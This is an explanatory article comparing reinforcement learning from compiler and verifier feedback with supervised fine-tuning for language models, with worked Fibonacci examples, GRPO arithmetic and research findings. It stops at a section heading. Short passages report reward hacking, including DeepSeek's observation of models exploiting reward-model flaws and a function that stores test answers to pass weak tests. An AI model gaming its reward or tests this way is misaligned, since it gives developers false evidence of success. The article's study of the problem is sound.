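# Reinforcement learning with compiler and verifier feedback for language models, compared with supervised fine-tuning

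## Learning from examples and learning from a score

In reinforcement learning with compiler and verifier feedback, a language model attempts a task, a separate program such as a compiler or test suite judges the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler method that trains the model on correct answers that people or other models have already written. Both are forms of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned general patterns from a very large body of text. Most developers use both, and much of the research is about what each one adds.

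### What supervised fine-tuning minimises

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

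Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this task to illustrate how a program can score a model's answer. Two lines are enough for a correct one:

```python
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
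```

In SFT this text serves as a reference output, and the model writes nothing of its own. The training software feeds it the prompt and the reference, and reads off at each position the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. From these probabilities it computes the cross-entropy loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

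Here x is the prompt, w_t is the token at position t of the reference, and θ stands for the weights. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Minimising this loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the entire reference, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) shows.

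The formula gives every position equal weight, so the digit 2, which determines whether the function is correct, counts as much as the variable's name.

### What reinforcement learning maximises

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, map the field's older vocabulary onto text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and a reward arrives once, for the finished output. One complete attempt is a rollout. The objective is the expected reward:

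$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

The symbol E denotes the average over prompts x from a dataset D and outputs y that the policy π itself samples. The function r assigns the reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a model that solves the Fibonacci task in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on that prompt. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, partly to keep its language fluent.

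No reference output appears in this formula, so the model can use any answer that scores well, whether it contains a loop or a recursion, but it gets much less information from each example. A reference specifies every token of one good answer, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes verifiable feedback as weak but scalable compared with the richer labels of SFT, and lists as an open question when such binary rewards are statistically sufficient. Verifiable feedback scales because a checker can judge as many attempts as a developer has the budget to generate. It also applies to attempts that the current model actually makes.

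### Four kinds of checker

A checker is any program that evaluates an output. The most basic kind is a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Python's compiler reports a syntax error if the colon at the end of the first line of `fib` is missing. Compilers for languages such as C++ and Rust also check types, so they would reject a version that declares an integer return type but returns text. But a function that returns 7 for every n compiles, so acceptance shows very little about whether the code is correct.

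A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Lambert's example has three tests, which require `fib(0)` to equal 0, `fib(1)` to equal 1 and `fib(10)` to equal 55. The function that always returns 7 fails all of them, but a function would pass if it stored those three answers and returned 0 for every other input.

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus close that gap by analyzing the code for all inputs at once, without running it. (Dafny has its own programming language and Verus works on Rust, so `fib` would first need translating.) The verifier needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. For `fib`, the result must equal the nth Fibonacci number, as defined in mathematics, for every n ≥ 0. The verifier uses the code and the specification to derive proof obligations, which are logical conditions that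 must all hold. For `fib`, these are that the answers for 0 and 1 are right, that the recursive case returns the required sum, and that the recursion eventually stops. An automatic solver then tries to prove each one. The function with three stored answers fails verification because it returns 0 for n = 2, where the specification requires 1.

Verification also has limits. The solver may fail to find a proof for a correct program until someone adds hints, and acceptance shows only that the program meets its specification. A specification that required only a non-negative result would accept a function that always returns 7. The specification above also sets no limit on running time. The two-line `fib` meets it, even though it makes 177 calls to compute `fib(10)` and more than three billion to compute `fib(45)`.

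A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs. A person or model states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, and a small core program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The theorem might be that every third Fibonacci number is even, or that a faster version of `fib` returns the same result as the slow one for every n. A model using a program verifier typically writes a program and some hints and leaves the solver to find the proof, whereas a model using a proof assistant is judged on the proof it writes, though Lean can fill in many routine steps automatically.

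### Why a verdict has no derivative

Neural networks train using derivatives. For each weight, the software computes how much the loss would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. SFT suits this procedure because the loss changes smoothly with the weights. A small change in a weight slightly changes the probability of the next reference token, which in turn slightly changes the cross-entropy.

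A compiler or test suite breaks the path. If the `2` in `fib` becomes a `3`, the function still compiles and still returns 0 for `fib(0)` and 1 for `fib(1)`, but `fib(10)` returns 89 and the test suite rejects it. The reward drops from 1 to 0, and there is no character between `2` and `3` that would earn a slightly smaller reward. A tiny change to the weights either leaves the sampled text and its reward the same, or changes a token, which may make the reward jump. The slope is zero in the first case and undefined in the second, and neither shows which way to move the weights. The software also can't work backwards through the compiler as it does through the layers of the network, because the compiler takes in characters and returns a verdict by fixed rules. Researchers therefore call such a reward non-differentiable.

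One response is to make the checker smooth. KC and Morrison describe differentiable interpreters, which replace normal program execution with a smooth mapping from code and inputs to outputs, so that derivatives can guide the search for a program. They reported in 2023 that these methods solved each problem from scratch and had not scaled to general-purpose languages such as C++ or Python.

Reinforcement learning leaves the checker unchanged and uses the average reward over possible attempts, called the expected reward. Suppose the model is certain of every token in `fib` except the digit, and gives `2` a probability of 0.60. An attempt with `2` scores 1 and an attempt with any other digit fails the tests and scores 0, so the expected reward is 0.60. If a change in the weights raises that probability to 0.61, the expected reward also rises to 0.61. Each attempt still either passes or fails,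 but the expected reward changes smoothly with the weights and therefore has a slope. Policy-gradient methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimate that slope from sampled attempts and their scores.

### Checkers and learned reward models

Rewards can also come from a learned model instead of compilers and tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this reward model is a second neural network, trained on pairs of answers with the preferred one labeled, that predicts how much people would like a new answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes preference tuning, where a learned model scores the answers, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program does. Lambert contrasts a prompt to explain opportunity cost with a prompt to add the primes below 20. An explanation can be clearer or more helpful, but it has no definitive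 right answer. For the sum, a few lines of code can extract the final number from a response and compare it with the correct answer, 77.

Either score can serve as r(x, y) in the objective, but they fail in different ways. A reward model is an approximation fitted to finite data, and long training favors whatever scores highly, including outputs that the reward model overrates. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks. During large-scale training it had observed reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of computing. It did use preference-based rewards for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked more hacking. The *Mellum2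 Technical Report* (2026) also reports choosing RLVR over RLHF, because every training prompt had a programmatic check and noise from a reward model could have overwhelmed the training signal. Checkers make mistakes too, as the function with three stored answers shows, but those mistakes are in tests and specifications that a person can read and repair.

The distinction between human preferences and verifiable rewards is less clear in practice than the names suggest. Preference judgments sometimes come from a language model instead of people. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had another language model judge them. Language models also do some of the scoring that is called verification. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language model grades a response against explicit criteria. When NVIDIA trained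 a specialist reasoning model for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it scored code by running tests but had a language model verify the answers in mathematics and science. The label RLVR on a 2026 technical report therefore does not mean that every reward came from a compiler or a test suite.

### From translation scores to RLVR

The basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied it to summarisation, translation and image captioning, with rewards that measured how far the model's text overlapped with a reference. These overlap scores are also non-differentiable. The main obstacle was the number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, so a randomly initialised model would almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues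 therefore started with a model already trained on cross-entropy and gradually moved it to training on its own predictions. Models are still usually trained by imitation before they are trained on rewards.

Their reward still depended on reference texts, but code offered a reward that didn't need them. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model using feedback on whether its code compiled. A few months later, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) based the reward on unit tests as well as compilation.

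*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name changed to "verifiable" because a test can verify code even when many different solutions are correct. Tülu 3 used no compiler, however. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, and the gains were modest. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-weight model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5%.

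Two months later, DeepSeek reported much stronger results. It trained R1-Zero without any SFT stage, rewarding only correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and adherence to a required format. Average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert counts R1 and OpenAI's o1, which came a few months earlier, as the first successful uses of this kind of training, and the rest of the industry soon followed. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek used SFT twice, once before the main reinforcement learning stage and once after it.

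By 2026 RLVR had become a routine stage of post-training, normally following SFT, and was used far beyond mathematics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers areas including software engineering, terminal use, search, safety and chat. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA ran RLVR and RLHF together and sent each sample to the matching verifier or reward model. For competitive-programming tasks, the verifier compiles the model's C++ code, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

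According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains separate specialists, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. During distillation, the final model writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token. Distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's earlier pipeline. Feedback from the checkers is used to train the specialists, and the released model then learns from the specialists.

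## When reference outputs are not enough

SFT is simpler than reinforcement learning and usually costs less, so a developer who already has good reference outputs needs a reason to use reinforcement learning. Researchers have offered several reasons, each describing a way a model can copy reference outputs well and still fail at the task. Some are stronger than others, and there is a theorem that a common form of reinforcement learning has no benefit under ideal conditions.

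### Low loss, broken program

A program works or fails as a whole, whereas SFT scores it one token at a time. Suppose a model chooses an acceptable token 99.5% of the time, its errors are independent, and any single error breaks the program. A 200-token program is then flawless with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per token the figure is 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to find how many steps a model with per-step accuracy p can complete at a success rate s:

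$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99.5% accuracy per token has a 50% chance of writing a program of about 138 tokens correctly. Raising accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that length fivefold, to about 690 tokens. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

It also assumes that someone knows which tokens are errors, which the loss does not show. Suppose two models have nearly learned the two-line `fib`. The first gives every correct token a probability of 1, except the digit in `n < 2`, which gets 0.5. The second always gets the logic right but names the parameter `n` half the time and `k` the other half, using the same name throughout each program. If the reference uses `n`, both models have a loss of 0.69, but half of the first model's programs fail their tests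 while all of the second's pass.

Real training runs show the same mismatch. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a graph reasoning task and tracked how far its distribution over whole outputs was from that of the data, a quantity that differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. This distance shrank steadily, but the chance of finding a correct answer among N samples sometimes fell. They attribute this to the loss being an average, while success among N samples depends on the tail, meaning the good outputs to which the model gives far too little probability. Their "coverage profile" measures the share of outputs whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more, and it predicted success better than the loss did when N was large. But they also prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and can do so faster than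 it improves the loss. So although the loss is a poor measure of progress, the training may still be working.

### One reference, many right answers

The model that wrote `k` was penalised for a correct program. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this situation formally. Each question has many correct answers, the training data contain one of them, and the learner succeeds if it produces any correct answer. They compare the assumption that the habits of the person who wrote the training answers come from a small set with the assumption that the rule for correctness does. Maximising likelihood, as SFT does, works under the first assumption. They prove that it can fail under the second, because it fits how the writer chooses among correct answers, and that choice may follow no learnable pattern. They then give a different algorithm that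 succeeds under the second assumption, using an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. This algorithm learns from demonstrations alone, without a checker, so the result is evidence against likelihood as an objective rather than against learning from demonstrations.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, November 2026) proves a stronger result, that demonstrations can lack information that no algorithm could recover. Its example has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. Under nearly all of the candidate rules, answer 1 is right for every prompt, and so is either 2 or 3, varying from prompt to prompt without any pattern. Under one exceptional rule, answer 1 is always wrong and both 2 and 3 are always right. If answer 1 never appears in the demonstrations, they fit both cases. A learner that answers 1 may then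 be wrong on every prompt, and one that answers 2 or 3 may be guessing on each new prompt. A single query to a checker about answer 1 distinguishes the two cases. The learner can then always answer 1 if the checker accepts it, and always answer 2 otherwise.

Even where both demonstrations and verdicts work, they can require different amounts of data. If each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, reaching an error rate of ε can take a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε^ℓ, while the number of verdicts grows roughly as 1/ε. With two correct answers per prompt, cutting the error rate to a tenth can take a hundred times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many verdicts. These are worst cases, over classes constructed for the purpose. The bound for verdicts also includes a factor of k, the number of possible answers, because a random guess has only a 1/k chance of hitting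 a given answer. This factor hardly matters when there are three possible answers, but the number of possible programs is astronomical, so verdicts on programs are of little use unless the model already guesses well.

### Errors that compound

During SFT the model predicts each token after a correct prefix taken from the reference. In use it predicts each token after whatever it has just written, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Ranzato and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning partly to cure it. The usual loop for Fibonacci numbers starts from 0 and 1 and returns `a`. Suppose the model slips and starts from 1 and 1:

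```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 1, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return b - a
```

The last line corrects the program's result, because `b - a` is the correct Fibonacci number. A model trained to copy only the usual loop has had no examples of what should follow `a, b = 1, 1`, so it will probably finish with `return a`, which gives 89 instead of 55 for `fib(10)`. In reinforcement learning, some of the model's own rollouts begin with this mistake, and any that end in `return b - a` receive the reward.

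Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that errors do accumulate in this way and make generated text worse. They also found that perplexity, a standard measure computed from the token loss, does not capture this accumulation.

A model trained to copy an expert does not necessarily fall further behind the expert as tasks get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound on the shortfall that does not depend on the task's length if training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does, if the total reward is bounded, as a pass-or-fail verdict is, and if the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Earlier theory held that the shortfall could grow with the square of the length, but the paper showed that this pessimism came largely from the analysis. Its experimental results with a simulated walking robot and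 an Atari game were consistent with this, though the results on language were less clear-cut.

The third condition, that the model can represent the author's distribution, is the most likely to fail. It can fail when a small model copies a much larger one, for example. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that next-token training can then settle on weights whose squared distance from the author's distribution grows as ε² times the output length, even if other weights would bring the squared distance within ε². They prove that every objective that sums token-level losses faces a barrier of this kind. So exposure bias should be a much bigger problem for a small model copying long outputs from a strong one than for a model that can match its source.

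Sinha and colleagues tested a related effect by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplying words turn by turn and asking for a running total. They edited the conversation history to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in models with over 200 billion weights. Accuracy held steady in the Qwen3 thinking models, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may explain this difference, but Sinha and colleagues suggest it may also arise because those models do not see their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also reduced the effect in ordinary models.

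Not all errors become more common as a task gets longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error in a record-processing task. Failures to recognise duplicates became more common as the task went on, while mistakes in processing the current record stayed about level. A running counter had no errors until the experimenters inserted irrelevant text before each step.

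A small experiment tests the choice of prefixes separately from the choice of reward. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) deliberately overtrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with SFT until its accuracy on grade-school maths fell to 42.0%. A student model then wrote its own partial answers and learned from the damaged teacher's continuations of them. The student reached 46.6%, surpassing its only source of supervision. But the original model had scored 44.8%, so most of the student's advantage over the teacher may come from avoiding the damage caused by overtraining.

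### Unmarked mistakes and limited authors

SFT does not give the model examples of wrong answers labeled as wrong. At each position, an update raises the score of the reference token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. This lowers the scores of harmless alternatives, such as a different variable name, as well as errors, such as a wrong digit.

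A model's own outputs are useful as negative examples only when something distinguishes the bad ones from the rest. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats them all as bad by training the model to prefer each reference to a fresh sample from the model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a simple version of SPIN makes exactly the same update as SFT on average. Lowering the probability of everything the model samples, good and bad alike, has no net effect on average because the probabilities must still add up to one.

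References can also be hard to obtain. Formal specifications for languages such as Dafny are scarce, and a developer who asks another model to write the missing answers inherits that model's errors. Joshi and colleagues prove that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but SFT gives no general reason to expect it to do better. A checker can be easier to write than a reference because it requires the rules of the problem, not its solution. *ReSyn* (2026) compares checkers and reference answers written by a language model, and accuracy on held-out problems rose faster with the checkers. All of the runs used reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how either approach compares with SFT. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) did include SFT, and found that reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-weight verifier led to better instruction following than SFT on the answers of a 120-billion-weight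 model.

### The objection that sampling creates no information

Swamy and colleagues set out an argument against reinforcement learning, mainly as it applies to preference tuning. Offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on pairs of compared answers, while online methods such as RLHF first train a reward model on the pairs and then use it to score fresh samples from the policy. The reward model contains only information extracted from the pairs, and the fresh samples contain no new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. On this view, the online method's extra steps are unnecessary.

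Their equivalence theorem formalizes this point. A policy can also serve as a reward model, because the log-probability it assigns to an answer y, which is the negative of the SFT loss, can be used as a score.

Both methods assume that the probability of people preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. The offline method fits the policy's own scores to the recorded preferences to get a policy π̂. The online method fits a separate reward model r̂ to the same preferences, then searches for the policy that maximizes average reward plus a bonus for varied outputs. The optimal policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)).

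If the separate reward model can express exactly the same scoring functions as the policy, both fits optimise the same formula over the same set of functions, so r̂ equals log π̂. Exponentiating r̂ then gives π̂, so the second stage, despite its sampling, returns the policy that the offline method had already found.

The theorem holds for any amount of data. It assumes that the two models can express the same functions, that both optimisations find the exact best solution, and that nothing keeps the policy close to its starting model. A second theorem covers the case where the policy is penalised for drifting from that model, provided it can represent the ideal solution.

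### Why online training won anyway

The assumptions are close enough to practice that one would expect the online and offline methods to perform almost equally well, and Swamy and colleagues tested this. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They used about 117,000 examples for an initial round of SFT and about 93,000 preference pairs for the next stage. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and used the same pairs. Both the offline and the online method used DPO with identical settings. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the team repeated each training run with three random seeds.

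Online training beat offline training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, and this lead held when the team varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline training, without new human judgments. The team then examined other explanations for the lead.

| Possible explanation | What the team did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
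| Online training does more work | Gave both methods the same number of steps, and tried a second pass of offline training | Online stayed ahead |
| Offline training strays too far from its starting model | Used the same penalty for straying in both | Online stayed ahead |
| Extra samples ease the search, even if redundant | Nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training | Win rate barely rose |
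| Reward models gain more from varied data | Took all pairs from one SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing winners | An online round still improved the offline model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Measured accuracy on familiar data too | Reward models were already better there |

The last result leaves the puzzle unsolved, because two models with the same starting point and data should not differ on familiar examples either. The team also rejects, without an experiment, the idea that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the reward model that labels them was trained only on the old data. They accept that these factors may contribute to the lead but conclude that none fully explains it.

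Their own explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that for many problems, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route requires knowing only that it must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze from anywhere requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, then a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging summaries from less data than a policy would need to learn the more complicated skill of writing them. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. On this account, the two stages add no information but make better use of limited data, so their advantage should vanish when data is unlimited.

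If the explanation is right, online training should lose its lead when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which left little to generate, and online training gained about one percentage point at most. In another, the score was the overlap with a human-written summary, and online training gained nothing. A reward model can't compute that score without in effect memorising the human summaries, which would make writing a good one trivial. The first test is weaker evidence because any benefit that grows with length, including recovery from compounding errors, would also disappear in a two-word answer. The second avoids that problem by keeping the longer summaries, but its result would also be expected under any theory in which the reward model has to be accurate.

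Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, undermine one piece of the supporting evidence. Swamy and colleagues had found that a policy's own log-probabilities predict preferences less accurately than a separate reward model does, and attributed this to the policy having to learn generation, which is harder. Razin and colleagues score an answer by how much training has changed its probability, and prove that such scores can rank answers correctly even when the policy cannot write a good one. For example, if training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion and does not raise the probability of wrong answers, the scores rank the answers correctly, but the policy will still almost never generate the correct one.

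They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than a separate reward model at 98.0%, but it failed to generate a single valid route. They attribute the weaker performance seen elsewhere to the particular words in an answer, because raising a policy's score for one phrasing may not raise its score for a paraphrase. This does not refute the idea of a smaller search, but it makes the idea harder to prove from reward-model accuracy.

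The gap also varies across subjects. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that it appears reliably for factual knowledge, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

### What an outside checker adds

The objection from information depends on where the reward comes from. In the equivalence theorem, the reward model is a function of the preference data, so its scores on new answers add no information to that data. A compiler or a test suite is not fitted to the demonstrations. When the model writes a Fibonacci loop that appears in no reference and the tests pass, the developer learns something about that loop that could not have been extracted from the references. The example from Hanneke and colleagues shows how useful one such fact can be. The data processing inequality still holds, but the rules of the language, the tests and the specification are additional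 sources of data.

How much a checker adds to reference outputs depends on the information its author put into it. Many mathematics datasets supply a worked solution with its final answer, and the checker just compares final answers. The model could have learned that answer from SFT, so the checker adds only evidence about which of the model's own lines of reasoning reach it. A test suite that covers cases missing from the references adds more, as does a specification that covers every input.

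With an outside checker, nobody also has to learn a rule for judging answers from limited data, which is the step the generation-verification gap was supposed to make easier. The gap still matters to the person who writes the checker. The three tests for `fib` take a minute to write, but a checker for good prose would take far longer, if anyone could write one at all.

### When to buy demonstrations first

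Demonstrations should come first when the model almost never succeeds. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have about a 0.6% chance of containing a success, and the failures don't show what a success would look like. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and at a 1% pass rate it carries an average of only 0.08 bits. Learning from a reference avoids this problem, and Foster and colleagues say that one of the main practical attractions of imitation is that the learner doesn't have to search for good behaviour. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) report an extreme case from a pilot on diagnosing failed training runs. Training on 1,200 demonstrations nearly solved the benchmark, while 15 steps of GRPO on the base model, a very short run, achieved almost nothing.

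The same applies when the model lacks a piece of knowledge. A model that has never seen the name of a function in a new software library could fail thousands of tests without guessing it, but one reference output that uses the function would show the name.

It is also better to start with demonstrations when experts can supply them cheaply, the outputs are short, and the model is large enough to match its source. Errors then have little room to compound. Demonstrations may be the only sensible option when no one can state the task's rules, or when checking an answer requires already having the correct one, as when a summary is scored by its overlap with human summaries.

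A developer who plans to follow SFT with reinforcement learning should not choose a saved version of the model by loss alone. Chen and colleagues found that a tournament between saved versions, designed to favour good coverage, picked ones that were more likely to produce a correct answer among many samples.

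## Turning a pass-or-fail verdict into a training update

A verdict labels a finished text as accepted or rejected but does not indicate which tokens to change. One identity from calculus is enough to turn that label into a weight update, and most of the later techniques are meant to reduce the noise in that update.

### Why the checker needs no derivative

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is a sum over every text the model could write:

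$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

The weights θ affect only the probabilities π. A compiler returns the same verdict on the same text whichever model wrote it, so r behaves as a constant when we take the derivative with respect to θ:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The checker's derivative has already dropped out, but the sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling can estimate it if every term contains the factor π, because the sum is then an average over texts that the model itself writes. The chain rule supplies that factor. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

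$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, also called the score-function gradient because statisticians call ∇log π the score. KC and Morrison write it token by token, since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. These terms also appear in the SFT loss. In practice, the software samples a program from the model, runs the checker, computes the gradient that SFT would use if that program were a reference, and multiplies it by the reward.

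In the Fibonacci example, the formula gives the right slope. Suppose the model's attempts differ only in whether they contain `2` or `3`, and a single weight θ controls the probability p of `2` through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.60, the expected reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.24. An attempt with `2` has a score of 1 − p = 0.40 and a reward of 1, so it contributes 0.40. An attempt with `3` has a score of −0.60 but a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing. The average over attempts is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24, which matches the slope.

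### Baselines and noise

Each attempt in that example gives an estimate of either 0.40 or 0, while the true value is 0.24. Estimates for real models are much noisier, because one verdict multiplies the gradients of thousands of tokens, most of which did not affect the outcome.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, and the result is called the advantage. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged, provided b does not depend on the attempt it is applied to. This is because probabilities add up to one, so the average of ∇log π is the derivative of 1, which is zero. With b = 0.6, the average reward in the example, an attempt with `2` contributes 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and an attempt with `3` contributes −0.6 × −0.60 = 0.36. The average is still 0.24, but the variance falls to a quarter of what it was. Failures now contribute too, because making a below-average text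 less likely raises the expected reward.

An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts the eventual reward from a partly written text. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained code models this way in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using results from compilers and unit tests. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek pointed out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that it is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token while the critic must predict it at every token.

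### GRPO on eight attempts

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which has no critic. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the group's average reward serves as the baseline, and the software divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

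Suppose the model attempts `fib` eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

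Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so in a passing program the parameter's name gets +1.73, the same as the crucial digit. But if all eight programs begin with `def fib(n):` and have the same length, the updates from those shared tokens cancel exactly. A name that has no effect on success appears about as often in failures as in passes, so its updates also cancel over many groups, though they may not in any one group.

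Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of the G attempts pass, the update for the prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where s̄₊ is the average score (the ∇log π above) of the passing attempts and s̄₋ is that of the failing ones. The difference between them points towards whatever distinguishes passes from failures. The multiplier σ is the group's standard deviation, which sets how far the weights move. The formula leaves out the adjustments for length, clipping and drift described below.

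| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier in GRPO (σ) | Multiplier without dividing by σ (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

### Reusing attempts safely

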